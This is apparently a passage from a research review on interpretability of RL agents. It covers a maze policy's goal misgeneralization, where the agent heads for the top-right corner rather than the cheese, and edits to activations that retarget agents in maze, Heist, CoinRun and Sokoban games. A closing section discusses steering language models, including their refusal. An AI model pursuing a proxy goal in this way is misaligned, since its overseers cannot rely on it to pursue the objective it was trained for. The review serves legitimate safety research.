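Transfer between mazes also fits the false corridor somewhat better. The vector from seed 0 works in the maze with seed 2, where the mouse passes the cheese and goes to the corner. The examples in Mini and colleagues' appendix imply that both mazes are 13 by 13, so their top-right squares are at the same place in the image. A signal tied to that place would transfer just as well as a more general one. In the maze with seed 28, the same vector makes the mouse go up and then right without quite reaching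 the corner.

The strangest result came when Turner added the vector from seed 1 in the larger maze with seed 60. The mouse navigated competently to the middle of the maze instead of the corner. The seed 1 maze is 3 by 3 and lies in the middle of the board, so its corridor to the extreme corner has to start there. If the vector acts like a false path, it might well draw the mouse to the middle, whereas a general pull toward the top right should not depend on where the source maze was. Turner doesn't offer an explanation, and this is only one pair of mazes.

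On this evidence, the vector is probably closer to a perceived path than to a goal. If so, it would identify something the corner bias responds to but not where the bias comes from, because an open path to the corner attracts the mouse only if the rest of the network already favours going there.

### Channels that push the mouse up or right

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* looked for the bias at the other end of the network, in the last convolutional layer. The post was a final project for ARENA, a training programme in AI safety research. Its author built two mazes that differ in a single wall, so that the path from the mouse to the cheese leads up in one and right in the other. Any part of the network with the same activations in both mazes can't account for the choice between the two moves. A large difference in an activation is worth investigating, especially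 if it is large compared with how much that activation usually varies between mazes.

Channel 121 changed a lot. The author rotated the two mazes to get eight in all, then added up the channel's activations in each one. The totals were 36.7 and 35.3 in the two mazes where the path to the cheese leads up, and at most 10.4 in the other six. A total ignores where in the grid the activations are, but the only spatial pattern the author found was high values around the mouse.

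The post then examined decision squares in 25 by 25 mazes, keeping only those where the channel's total was above 30. The mouse went up when the cheese was in the corner region, where the path to the cheese almost always led up. It still went up about 95 per cent of the time when the cheese was elsewhere, even though this usually took it away from the cheese.

Channel 73 behaves in the same way for moves to the right, so closely that the author checked three times for a mistake in the code. These are the results for decision squares where its total was above 30:

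| Cheese position | What lies to the right | Mouse goes right | Mouse goes elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the corner region | Cheese | 98% | 0% |
| In the corner region | Corner | 0% | 2% |
| Outside the corner region | Cheese | 33% | 0% |
| Outside the corner region | Corner | 65% | 2% |

In 2 per cent of cases in each setting, the corner was to the right but the mouse went another way, so a high total doesn't guarantee that the mouse moves right.

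The author interprets the final layers as using a high total in channel 121 as a signal that the path to the cheese leads up. The final layers respond to this signal the same way everywhere, although it is reliable in training and misleading elsewhere. If so, goal misgeneralization might be traceable to particular channels that become inaccurate when the cheese moves.

A simpler reading is that the channels mean "go up" and "go right" and never referred to the cheese. They come just before the fully connected layers, so the network may already have computed a direction by then. In training, the correct direction was always the one to the cheese, so the two meanings would be impossible to tell apart. If this reading is correct, the channels show how the network carries out its choice of the corner, and the reason for that choice lies earlier in the forward pass.

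The comparison between the two settings also didn't control for distance, as the author points out. Decision squares are on average closer to the cheese and the corner when the cheese is in the corner region, so distance may explain part of the contrast. Channel 121 does indicate the way to the cheese less often as the cheese gets farther from the corner, and the mouse also reaches the cheese less often.

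The post lists eight more channels that seem to favour one or two directions, including 71 for up, 112 for left and 123 for down, but its author confirmed only 121 and 73 on random mazes. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) also describes channels with assigned directions, in an agent that plays the box-pushing game Sokoban. Those channels store moves for places all over the board, while channels 121 and 73 are active only near the mouse.

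### Switching off channel 121

To find out whether channel 121 causes upward moves, the author of the ARENA study set it to zero and ran the policy in 1,000 mazes of 15 by 15 squares with the cheese exactly in the bottom-right corner. The mouse starts at the bottom left, so it seldom needs to go up to reach this cheese, and a channel that often pushes it up should do more harm than good. The author therefore predicted that zeroing the channel would help. Success rose from 40 to 52 per cent:

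| | Original policy found the cheese | Original policy did not |
|---|---|---|
| Edited policy found the cheese | 36.6% | 15.7% |
| Edited policy did not | 3.5% | 42.2% |

The original policy's success rate is 36.6 + 3.5 = 40.1 per cent, and the edited policy's is 36.6 + 15.7 = 52.3 per cent. The four cells add up to only 98 per cent, so 20 mazes are missing. The most likely cause is a misprint in the last cell, which should perhaps be 44.2. Correcting it would not change either success rate. Even if the original policy alone succeeded in all 20 missing mazes, its rate would be 42.1 per cent, still about ten percentage points below the edited policy's.

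The gain is too large to be due to chance. The outcome changed in 192 mazes, and about 96 of these changes should have been improvements if zeroing the channel made no difference. In fact 157 were, almost nine standard deviations more. The 3.5 per cent of mazes where the edited policy did worse are harder to interpret. If the policy sampled its moves at random in these runs, as it normally does, some outcomes would change between two runs of the same unedited network, so the edit may not have caused all of the worse results.

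So channel 121 does push the mouse up. This doesn't make zeroing it a remedy for goal misgeneralization, because the author deliberately chose mazes where a push upward is usually unhelpful. The same edit might well lower the success rate when the cheese is at the top left, but the author reports no such test and no comparison with zeroing other channels. The choice of 15 by 15 mazes was also favourable, because the policy very rarely reaches cheese at the bottom right of a 25 by 25 maze. Both policies failed in more than 40 per cent of the mazes, so much of the pull toward the corner remains without this channel.

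### A preference for moves or for a place

If some channels push the policy up and others push it right, its bias toward the top-right corner might only be a bias toward those two moves. A maze where the path to the corner leads left for a while can distinguish these explanations. Trim and Grayston tried such a maze in 2024, in a later study of the corner bias that relied mainly on the policy's move probabilities and on saliency maps, which show how strongly each part of the image influences the network's output.

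They first removed the cheese from a maze, and the policy went up with a probability of more than 80 per cent, which would fit either idea. They then put the mouse where it could go up or left, and where left led to the corner. It went left with a probability of 96 per cent. This suggests that the policy is drawn to a place and works out the route there. Channels 121 and 73 would then have high activations when the route leads up or right, as they also would if they carried out a choice made earlier.

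Trim and Grayston next put the cheese at the bottom left. The policy gave a 69 per cent probability to moving right, away from the cheese. The saliency map highlighted the mouse and a broad area at the top right, but the cheese only slightly. Like the top-right vector, this suggests that the policy's moves depend on what the top-right part of the image looks like.

The researchers wondered whether the corner was a subgoal, a place the policy visits first on its way to the cheese. If so, a mouse already in the corner should head for the cheese. In their test, the probability of moving left, towards the cheese, was less than 10 per cent, and the probability of moving down was about 51 per cent. The remaining 40 per cent or so must be the probability of standing still or moving up or right, none of which takes a mouse out of the corner. The subgoal idea therefore looks wrong, at least for this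 maze.

Each of these probabilities comes from a single maze, and the paper doesn't identify which of the fifteen networks produced them, even though the networks differ in how readily they go for the cheese. The results are better read as examples of the bias than as estimates of its strength.

Trim and Grayston also looked for structure inside the network by grouping the cells of a layer according to their values across all channels. In an early layer, they saw hints that information about the mouse spreads along the corridors, with one kind of signal on the path to its right and another on the path above it. They compare this to a flood fill, which starts at one square and repeatedly marks the open squares next to those already marked. A similar process could supply the directions that channels 121 and 73 carry later, but Trim and Grayston call the patterns fuzzy. They applied the same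 method to the layer with the cheese-tracking channels and found no group of cells that represented the corner.

### Many components voting on a move

The ARENA study ends with a hypothesis about how the network chooses. Many components each respond to something in the maze and push for a particular move, and the last layers add up the pushes. In a simple version, the total for a move $a$ is

$$V(a)=\sum_i w_{i,a}h_i,$$

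where $h_i$ is how active component $i$ is and $w_{i,a}$ is how strongly it favours the move. At a decision square with the cheese to the left and the corner to the right, the mouse tends to go to the corner if $V(\text{right})$ is larger than $V(\text{left})$. Some components become active for the move to the cheese and others for the move to the corner, so the outcome can vary from maze to maze without any single switch between two goals.

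A commenter noted that this resembles shard theory, the view that a trained agent contains several motivational circuits that activate in different contexts and jointly determine what it does. The author agreed that the theory fits well.

As it stands, the hypothesis could fit nearly every policy, because the last layers of almost any network add up weighted inputs, and that sum could count as a vote. It is specific only if one can identify the components and show that some respond to the cheese and others to the corner. Channels 121 and 73 don't show this separation, because each is active for both destinations.

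The author also zeroed the sixteen channels that seemed most important for telling the first two mazes apart. Many of the arrows in the vector field changed, but the mouse would still have gone to the cheese. This is expected if many channels jointly determine the mouse's direction, but it would also happen if the effects of the sixteen channels partly cancelled out. Zero is also a poor replacement value for some channels in this layer, so resampling would have been a better test. For example, channel 7 (unrelated to the cheese-tracking channel 7) normally has values between about 20 and 55.

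Some components may push toward the corner because the network first learned to go to the top right and only later to go to the cheese. Training may have stopped once the network succeeded every time, before the old tendency had disappeared. The post calls this explanation a wild guess. Copies of the network saved at different stages of training would show whether it learned to go to the corner first.

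Nobody has reported an experiment that combines the two lines of evidence. Such an experiment could add the top-right vector halfway through the network and record channels 121 and 73 at the end. If the vector works through these channels, their totals should rise at the squares where it turns the mouse up or right, and holding the channels at their unedited values should cancel much of the vector's effect.

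## Deciding what goals the policy can be said to have

At least four descriptions of the policy fit some of the results so far:

- It has one goal, the corner.
- It has several goals, and the maze determines which of them is active.
- Its cheese-tracking channels only register where the cheese is, and contain nothing like a motivation to reach it.
- It is a collection of rules about which way to move, with no destination represented anywhere.

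These descriptions lead to different expectations about new mazes. They also differ on whether the edits changed the policy's goals or merely misinformed it.

### One goal, the corner

If the policy only navigates to the upper right corner, as Langosco and colleagues proposed, the mouse should go there wherever the cheese is and get the cheese only when it is on the way. Edits to the cheese signal should have no effect. The network trained with the cheese always in the extreme corner square fits this description, since it never detours to get cheese.

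In a comment on the first post by Mini and colleagues, Turner argues that the description can't be right for the network trained on the 5 by 5 region. "Go to the top right 5x5… and then what?" he asks. The mouse earns no reward until it finds the cheese, even if it has already reached the region.

This argument rules out a mouse that walks to the corner and stops, but not one that walks to the region and wanders until it reaches the cheese by chance. Wandering reduces the discounted reward only slightly, because the discount used in training was mild. A wandering mouse would also find the cheese more often when the cheese is near the corner, as the real mouse does.

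The policy's behavior at the decision square is evidence against the wandering mouse, which goes to the corner first and searches afterwards. The unedited policy usually moves towards the cheese there, and subtracting the cheese vector usually stops it from doing so. A wandering mouse would take the corner branch in both cases.

Training on the 5 by 5 region didn't produce agents that always go to the cheese. Turner argues that it would have if training selected policies for maximum reward, with inductive biases (the network's built-in leanings toward some solutions over others) only breaking ties. He writes that people often talk as if training works this way, and he takes the result to falsify the most confident versions of that view.

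Another commenter asked whether anyone holds this view. If reward took priority over everything else, training would nearly always produce a network that memorized its training data, and the commenter had never really seen anyone predict that. So Turner may be arguing against a view that few people hold.

His argument also has a gap, because reward in training depends only on what the policy does in training mazes. A policy that goes to cheese near the corner and otherwise heads for the corner would earn full reward in those mazes, and so would a policy that always goes to the cheese. Even if reward had absolute priority, it couldn't favour one over the other. We can therefore learn little about how much priority reward has from the mouse's failures with cheese elsewhere, unless we assume that a policy must pursue one simple goal in every maze, which Turner rejects.

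His narrower point is sound, since going to the corner would not by itself have earned full reward in the 5 by 5 setting. But goal misgeneralization only requires a proxy that correlates with the intended objective in training, even if pursuing that proxy would not earn full reward.

### Several goals, activated by context

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues "multiple context-dependent goals". They drew this idea from shard theory, which compares how AI systems are trained with how humans learn during their lives. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Quintin Pope, a leading shard theory researcher, contrasts coherently pursuing a single utility function with having "a mishmash of contextually activated desires".

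A shard is a part of the network that, in certain situations, pushes behaviour toward something that previously led to reward. In training, every reward came from cheese near the top right. Under shard theory, we would therefore expect the policy to have one tendency to approach cheese and another to approach the top right, each strongest in mazes that resemble the training mazes. Turner adds that each goal consists of smaller circuits that researchers can manipulate separately, and that we can use the rewards an agent receives to predict what goals it will form.

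The team recorded predictions throughout the project and promised to share the outcome whether or not it was impressive. In one forecasting question, they asked readers to assign probabilities to three possibilities: the network has a single objective that it "plans" over, it has several contextually activated goals, or it has something weirder than both. One reader answered 10, 60 and 30 per cent. Another, who had worked on the Heist agent, answered 80, 15 and 5.

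Answers like these are hard to score because the question only required the network to have a single objective "in some reasonable sense", which is too vague to determine which answer is correct. The reader who favoured a single objective also gave an 85 per cent chance that the team would conclude that the policy combines a cheese-seeking part and a corner-seeking part. This reader may have thought that two parts could serve one objective, or may have expected the team to be wrong.

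The team's expectations about behaviour were easier to check, and they had mixed success:

- The mouse should prefer cheese that is close to the top right. This was the strongest effect in the regressions. However, anyone who expects a network to do worse in mazes unlike its training would predict the same.
- The mouse should prefer cheese that is close in a straight line, even after controlling for walking distance. The evidence for this is weak.
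- The mouse should be more likely to choose the cheese when the decision square is near the corner. The first post's regression gave the opposite sign, which the team later put down to a statistical artefact.

To test the claim that rewards let us predict goals, a later commenter offered to bet that Dreamer, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment, would produce an agent that finds the cheese in test mazes more often than the 69 per cent in the first post. If another algorithm produced clearly different goals from the same training mazes and rewards, the rewards alone would not be enough to predict an agent's goals.

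### The mazes that fit neither goal

Shard theory also led the team to overlook some of the evidence. They had expected at least a cheese goal and a top-right goal, and "wrote off deviations" such as the maze with seed 0, where the mouse goes to neither the cheese nor the corner. In the first post, they call this a mistake they had only recently noticed and say the agent's goals are richer than those two. The later paper still describes "at least two distinct objectives" and mentions mazes like seed 0 in a footnote, but gives no count of them.

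The missing count affects how we should read the regression. Some of the runs in which the mouse missed the cheese ended at the corner, and others ended elsewhere. The regression therefore predicts only whether the mouse reached the cheese, and it can't show that the mouse had the goal of reaching the corner in the remaining runs.

Nor does a predictable choice imply several goals. Suppose that a cheese goal and a corner goal push with strengths $s_{\text{cheese}}(x)$ and $s_{\text{corner}}(x)$, which depend on the maze $x$, and that the probability $p$ of choosing the cheese follows

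$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=s_{\text{cheese}}(x)-s_{\text{corner}}(x).$$

Now suppose instead that the policy has one fixed objective. It assigns a value $U$ to each outcome, such as getting cheese at a certain place after a certain number of steps, and the policy usually picks the more valuable outcome:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta\left[U_{\text{cheese}}(x)-U_{\text{corner}}(x)\right],$$

where $\beta$ measures how reliably it does so. If each strength equals $\beta$ times the corresponding value, the two policies make exactly the same choices. Mini and colleagues are right that the choice depends on the maze and isn't random, but that is true in both cases.

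Telling them apart requires a feature that changes the context but not the outcomes. Straight-line distance is such a feature, so the straight-line effect would be useful evidence if it were well established.

### Belief or motivation

One reader anticipated another problem when predicting whether something that steers the mouse's decisions would be stored in an obviously interpretable way. The answer depended on how the question was read. The reader put the probability at about 99 per cent if early detection of the cheese counted, but at 15 per cent if the question was about the inputs to the final linear layers.

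The same problem came up under the first post, when CatGoddess asked why the team called channel 55 part of the agent's "cheese-seeking motivation". The channel might only encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is. When someone moves the cheese, we would expect the agent's belief to change rather than its motivation.

Grietzer replied with his conjecture that channels such as 42 and 88 each start a slightly different cheese-seeking computation, and he called each channel a "perceptual gate" to one of them. His reply partly concedes the point, because such a channel carries information about the cheese, and the computation it starts produces the push toward the cheese.

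Turner said he would count changing where the agent thinks the cheese is as changing its cheese-seeking motivation. For him, this motivation is the part of the network's computation that attracts the mouse to a region of the maze, whose location depends on where the cheese is, if there is any. He added that every motivation must consist of simple operations that aren't themselves motivational. Researchers who find these operations may wonder where the motivation really is.

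CatGoddess agreed that motivation reduces to simpler parts and that changing a belief can redirect this mouse, but doubted that such edits would control a more capable agent. With a smart agent that makes complicated plans, there may be no reliable way to produce a kind of behaviour such as "pet all the cats in the environment" by changing its beliefs. For example, convincing a taxi driver that the station has moved will change the route only if the driver is going to the station, and it won't make the driver want to go there. CatGoddess thought that other parts of an agent might allow more general control, and would call those parts its values.

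Turner agreed. He didn't think redirecting the search process of a very capable AI was practical, and he was more interested in how training forms motivational circuits and in new ways to steer models. By the end of the exchange, the two disagreed mainly about what to call channel 55.

The eleven channels still mark the distant cheese that the mouse often ignores, and adding the cheese vector doesn't change the mouse's choice. If the channels held the motivation itself, we would expect their values to depend on how strongly the mouse seeks the cheese. Whatever determines whether the mouse acts on the cheese's position therefore probably comes later in the network. The first post's summary similarly calls the channels "inputs to goal-oriented circuits", but the paper's abstract calls them "goal representations".

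A simple check would be to compare, across many mazes, channel 55's value at the cheese with the probability that the mouse moves towards the cheese at the decision square. If the value is just as high when the mouse ignores the cheese, that would be evidence that the channel encodes a belief. If the value is lower in those cases, the channel may also encode something like how attractive the cheese is.

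*ML Interpretation Shard Theory* (2022), a blog post from before the maze study, describes how context could affect perception. The network might interpret the current situation by comparing it with situations that led to reward, then take the action that fits. It would have "perceptual shards", each with its own interpretation of the situation, instead of shards that form around behaviours.

Channel 121 could be an example, since *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* found that it reliably indicates the way to the cheese only when the cheese is in the corner region. If the channel means "the cheese is up", the mouse is mistaken about the way to the cheese and may not be pursuing another goal. That mistake would be odd, because the eleven channels halfway through the network still mark the cheese's correct position. The simpler reading, that channel 121 just means "go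 up", avoids this problem.

*ML Interpretation Shard Theory* also considers whether the network is "one big circuit", too tightly coupled to separate into meaningful parts. The edits are evidence against an extreme version of this, because subtracting the cheese vector removes most of the cheese-seeking but the mouse can still find its way around.

### Rules for moving, with no goal

The policy could also be a set of rules that never refer to a destination. One reader forecast something close to this. Some filters would make moves up and right more probable, while others would detect particular offsets between the mouse and the usual cheese corner and bias moves toward that corner. A mouse following such rules could look as if it wanted the corner simply because moving up and right usually worked in training.

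Channels 121 and 73, which push the mouse up and right, fit the idea that the policy prefers those moves. A mouse with this preference could easily get stuck on the right-hand side of the maze with seed 0, but the preference can't explain why the unedited policy moves down in that maze's right-most column. It also can't explain why Trim and Grayston's mouse went left when left led to the corner.

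The effects of clamping are even harder to explain with rules like these, because changing one activation can lead the mouse along winding corridors to an empty square. A rule that pushed the mouse straight towards a signal would leave it stuck behind the first wall, so the network must combine the target's position with the layout of the maze. If a goal representation is anything that, when set to a square, makes moves throughout the maze lead there, channel 55 roughly qualifies for targets near the top-right path but does much worse for targets far from it.

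A defender of the rules could reply that the cheese signal spreads along the corridors and the mouse follows it, which is also just a rule. But this rule leads the mouse to a destination, so the description closely resembles shard theory. One critic complains that shard theory merely renames the common assumption that neural networks are sets of heuristics. Turner answers that people who make this assumption usually picture a collection of shallow statistical functions, whereas shard theory is about heuristics that interlock and gradually build up intelligence. Another commenter prefers shard theory to the older models but thinks it leaves out the crucial middle stage between simple rules like "if there is a diamond nearby, go to it" and shards that negotiate like rational agents.

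Good navigation doesn't show that the network plans, either. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al.) defines a plan as a sequence of actions from a start state to a goal state, and search as considering many plans and picking the best by some criterion. A maze without loops has only one route to a fixed destination without backtracking, so there are no alternatives to compare, and a signal spreading along the corridors would find the same route as a search.

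### Which results distinguish the descriptions

The table compares the four descriptions with the main results. "Move rules" here means simple rules, without a signal that spreads from a target.

| Result | Corner only | Several goals | Channels as belief | Move rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mouse often turns off its route for cheese | Conflicts | Fits | Fits | Fits if some rules respond to cheese |
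| Cheese far from the corner attracts it less | Fits only if the mouse wanders | Fits | No bearing | Fits |
| One clamped activation can redirect it through corridors | Conflicts | Fits | Fits | Conflicts |
| Adding the cheese vector barely changes its choice | Fits | Conflicts if the vector holds the motivation | Fits | No bearing |
| In some mazes it reaches neither cheese nor corner | Conflicts | Conflicts if there are only two goals | No bearing | Needs more than "up and right" |
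| It goes left when left leads to the corner | Fits | Fits | No bearing | Conflicts |

For the 5 by 5 network, the results rule out the corner as the only goal. They also make simple move rules unlikely, although the last row comes from a single maze in an unidentified network.

The belief description is compatible with the idea of several goals, because the first concerns what the eleven channels encode and the second concerns what the rest of the network does with that information. The best-supported account combines them: the channels encode where the cheese is, and later layers use this information more in some mazes than in others. The results don't show whether those later layers contain several goals, one objective that weighs places against each other, or interlocking rules.

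### Experiments that would help

The first experiment would use several hundred mazes without cheese. Each would have a fork where the path to the corner starts left or down, and the other branch starts up or right but leads to a dead end. A mouse drawn to the corner should take the path to it, while one that follows simple move rules should take the dead-end branch. The experimenters should also record where the mouse is after 500 steps. If it tends to end up in other kinds of places, that would suggest further goals. Recording this for mazes with cheese too would provide the missing count of runs that reach neither the cheese nor the corner.

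A second experiment could test for a single fixed objective by drawing the same 13 by 13 maze, with a decision square, at different places on the 25 by 25 board. The distances inside the maze would stay the same, so if the policy has a single objective defined by the cheese and the maze's own corner, its choice should not change. If context activates its goals, the choice should probably change as the maze moves towards the top right, although the pulls of the cheese and the corner might both grow and partly cancel out.

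The network never saw off-centre mazes in training, so the experimenters would first have to check that it can still navigate them. They should also record the eleven channels. If the channels mark the cheese equally strongly everywhere but the choice changes, the context must affect the choice through something other than the strength of the cheese signal.

Neither experiment fully separates belief from motivation, because this network was only trained to reach the cheese. A new network could be trained on mazes containing both cheese and a second object, with the wall colour indicating which one gives the reward. Channels that mark the cheese regardless of wall colour would encode its position, and channels that switch to whichever object gives the reward would encode the goal. If the network had both kinds, clamping each in turn would show whether they affect the mouse differently.

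## Repeating the analysis on other agents

The maze network had only one kind of object to find. Researchers have since studied the internals of agents that must distinguish several kinds of object or plan far ahead, and an earlier project had edited an agent that avoids obstacles. Only some of these agents had dedicated object channels, and the kind of edit that worked best varied by game.

### Blinding an agent to buzzsaws

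In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), published three years before the maze study, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues edited an agent that plays CoinRun. In this platform game, the player dodges buzzsaws and enemies to reach a coin at the end of the level. Like the maze policy, the agent is a convolutional network without memory, trained with PPO. They worked on the third of its five convolutional layers because they found the others much harder to interpret.

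They used integrated gradients to estimate how much each activation in this layer raised or lowered the critic's estimate of future reward. They then summarized these contributions as a few directions, each a weighting of the layer's 32 channels. One direction responded to buzzsaws and another to enemies moving left. To blind the agent to a direction $v$, they changed the next layer's weights so that it would respond to the activations $a$ at each position as if they were

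$$a' = a-\frac{v\cdot a}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,v.$$

This removes the part of $a$ that lies along $v$. Each direction was close to a single channel, so the edit is almost the same as disconnecting one channel from the next layer. They made the edit by hand, without optimization. It is permanent, unlike the maze edits, which have to be repeated on every forward pass.

The table shows the percentage of 10,000 levels that each version failed, by the object that ended the run.

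| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The buzzsaw edit made deaths by buzzsaw 34 times as common and left other kinds of death about as common as before. The enemy edit was less selective, since deaths from enemies moving right rose from 12 levels to 97. This may be because enemies can change direction.

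The last row shows the effect of complete blindness to buzzsaws. The buzzsaw edit produced only 39 per cent of that effect, and repeating the procedure produced no more than about 50 per cent without harming other abilities. Hilton and colleagues conclude that the network has other ways of detecting buzzsaws. The maze researchers reached a similar conclusion about cheese, but they compared real cheese with an artificial signal that may have imitated it badly. Making the buzzsaws invisible avoids that problem.

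Early in the maze project, Turner gave a 70 per cent chance that adding and subtracting vectors would work at least as well as this buzzsaw edit. He lowered it to 40 per cent when he realized that buzzsaws move across the agent's field of view. The cheese vector hides cheese at roughly one place in the image, so a similar vector would stop hiding a buzzsaw as soon as it moved, whereas disconnecting a channel works wherever the buzzsaw is.

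Hilton and colleagues also suggest that object channels appear because an agent trains on many different levels. They trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels, and two researchers judged what share of each agent's features were interpretable. The average was 20 per cent with 100 levels, 14 per cent with 1,000 and 84 per cent with 100,000. The judges could partly guess how many levels an agent had trained on, so these figures are only a rough guide. The maze network trained on 100,000 mazes, and its cheese-tracking channels might have been much harder to find if it had trained on a few hundred.

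### Four objects, one set of channels

A master's thesis at the University of Cape Town aimed to extend the maze study to an agent with several targets. In Heist, another Procgen game, the agent collects up to three keys, always in the order blue, green, red, to open the matching locks and reach a gem. The network follows the CoinRun agent's design, with five convolutional layers, and was trained for about 800 million steps.

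The thesis first looked for channels dedicated to one object. The agent walked through a T-shaped maze with an object at the end of one arm. At each step, the thesis measured every channel's average activation with each of the three keys and the gem at that position. The same channels were active for all four objects, but at different levels. The averages for different objects rose and fell almost together during the walk, with mean correlations of 0.956 and 0.931 in the last two convolutional layers.

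The agent took the same route in all four versions, so a channel that responded only to the agent's position would also have a correlation close to 1. The steady gap between the levels for different objects is therefore better evidence for shared channels than the correlations are.

The Heist and maze networks may still work in the same way. Cheese is the only target in the maze, so the channels that track it could equally be channels for any target. The Heist network also has channels dedicated to particular objects, but earlier in the network. In its first layer, five channels each identify the blue key with more than 90 per cent accuracy, five identify the red key this accurately and three the gem.

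### Adding one number to a whole layer

If the activation level indicates which object is the target, shifting the level might change the target. The thesis tested this by adding the same constant to every activation in a layer. The maze was cross-shaped, with no locks and one object in each arm.

| Layer | Constant added | First object collected |
|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional layer | 0 | Blue key, 93% |
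| Last convolutional layer | +4.8 | Green key, 94% |
| Last convolutional layer | −5.8 | Red key, 52% |
| Second convolutional layer | +0.30 | Red key, 75% |
| Second convolutional layer | +0.40 | Gem, 12% |

In the first layer, the best constant sent the agent to the gem 50 per cent of the time. The agent could still navigate, but it more often collected nothing when the constant was extreme.

Under the proposed explanation, negative activations mark places the agent still has to visit. The activations around each object rise towards zero as the agent collects it. In one channel, the average activation rose from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8. Adding a positive constant would therefore imitate a later stage of the game, when the blue key is gone and the green one is next.

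This explains the switch to green but not the rest of the table. If raising the activations moves the game forward, a larger positive constant should lead to the red key and then the gem. But in the last layer, the red key needs a negative constant, which the thesis tentatively attributes to some kind of wraparound. In the second layer, a positive constant leads to the red key. The thesis acknowledges that it is hard to predict which constant will select which object, so finding the right one takes trial and error.

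### Clamping regions to zero

In a more direct test, activations were clamped to zero in three arms of the cross, and the agent went to the fourth arm in every trial. When the objects were shuffled between arms, the agent still avoided the clamped regions, whichever object was there. Clamping 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to produce this effect every time.

This is almost the reverse of clamping in the maze, where a large positive value attracts the mouse. It is also better evidence about normal operation, because these channels are often zero, while the maze edit used a value far above the normal range. But the negative regions follow the corridors, so setting them to zero might erase information about where the corridors are as well as which ones the agent still needs to visit. Clamping the activations in each arm to the values they have after the agent has collected that arm's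 object would help separate these explanations.

The thesis also reports that steering towards or away from an object with vectors of the kind used in the maze was far less effective than adding a constant. Adding the cheese vector did almost nothing because it strengthened a signal that was already clear, and steering towards an object may fail for the same reason. It is harder to explain why steering away fails, because hiding the blue key should free the agent to go for another object.

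According to the thesis's summary, one could retarget the mouse by ablating the maze policy's cheese channels. Ablating a channel means removing its signal, usually by setting it to zero, but zeroing channel 55 only weakened the pull towards the cheese. Mini and colleagues redirected the mouse by setting one activation to +5.5.

### Looking for hidden object channels

The Heist channels might look shared only because each one mixes several signals. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to separate such signals. It is trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a larger set of features, only a few of which should be active at once. The thesis used five sparse autoencoders for each of the last two layers, each with four times as many features as the layer had channels. If the agent's network had separate signals for the keys and the gem, the autoencoders might be expected to have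 a separate feature for each.

It did not. The features followed the same pattern as the original channels, and clamping a single feature could redirect the agent to several objects, depending on the value it was clamped to. The agent played about as well with the rebuilt activations as with the real ones.

The check would be stronger if the autoencoders had been forced to describe the layer in terms different from its individual channels. They reproduced nearly all of the variance, and with four features per channel, they could have done so largely by copying the channels. Also, most of the clamping values that worked, for both channels and features, were beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activations. Clamping with such values shows how later layers respond to extreme inputs, which may not be how the agent normally chooses a target.

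Most of the thesis's results come from one saved copy of one network. The negative regions also appeared in copies from other stages of training, but individual channels changed roles between stages. A list of channels like the maze study's eleven might therefore be accurate for only one stage.

### Channels that store a route

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. Taufeeque and colleagues studied a recurrent agent, which keeps activations from one step to the next. They labelled 59 of its 96 channels as path channels. A high activation on a square in one of these channels means that the agent plans to move, or push a box, in a certain direction from there.

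To test the labels, they erased the values the channels had stored from the previous step and let the network recompute the channels from the current image. This keeps the activations closer to those seen in training than setting the channels to zero would.

| Channels erased | Drop in levels solved |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

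The middle row shows that the number of path channels alone does not explain why they matter more. Taufeeque and colleagues also edited activations to make the agent take a different action than the one it was about to take, and counted successes over 10,000 moves. Editing the channels that hold the next action worked 99.7 per cent of the time, and editing those for the paths of boxes worked 86.3 per cent of the time. The maze study has no comparable count of how often a clamped activation gets the mouse to its target.

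The Sokoban study also explains how the network computes a route. Some of its convolutional filters extend a path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and others turn the path at corners. Obstacles put negative values in the path channels, and the same filters carry these values back along the path and erase its last few steps, so that another route can replace it. Negative activations mark dead ends in this agent, whereas they mark places to visit in the Heist agent.

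The explanation also implied that multiplying the path-extending filters by 1.4 should help longer paths persist. The agent had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, but with this change it solved a 40 by 40 level. Four other networks trained from different random starting points contain similar filters. For the maze networks, by contrast, nobody has traced how the later layers turn the cheese's position into a route, and there is only one network for each size of training region.

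*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, a blog post that names the maze study as the most directly relevant earlier work, considers retargeting infeasible in the Sokoban agent's environment. It instead studies a transformer with 5 million parameters that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The post uses probes, simple classifiers that read information from activations, to find where the network represents intermediate goals. Editing these representations had little success. Retraining a small subset of the network's weights worked better and changed the rewards that the agent pursued.

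### From the cheese vector to language models

Computing the cheese vector takes only two forward passes and a subtraction. Turner conjectured that equally simple edits could deeply change language models. For example, one could run a model on a prompt that invites a nice reply and another that invites an unkind one, then add the difference in activations, a "niceness vector", to later forward passes.

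He compared the idea to recording a person's brain activity while they watch television, with and without the smell of a donut. Adding the difference to their brain activity later, at work, would make them want donuts. The maze results don't support this analogy well, because adding the cheese vector barely affected the mouse. Subtracting it did work, which would be like making a person stop noticing a donut on the table.

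Turner also hoped that many vectors could be combined. If each can be added strongly or weakly, subtracted strongly or weakly, or left out, $n$ vectors give $5^n$ settings, which is nearly ten million for ten vectors. He said he didn't know why such edits leave the network's other computations intact. He initially put the chance that they would work in language models at 60 per cent, lowered it to 35 per cent on 4 March 2023, and raised it to 65 per cent five days later, after further results and reading about related work.

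The conjecture was partly right. *RoboIRS* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists truthfulness, refusal and sentiment among the properties that researchers have changed in language models by editing activations. But the edits are unreliable, and the evaluations mentioned in the discussion of the cheese vector found that a common type of edit often moves behaviour in the wrong direction.

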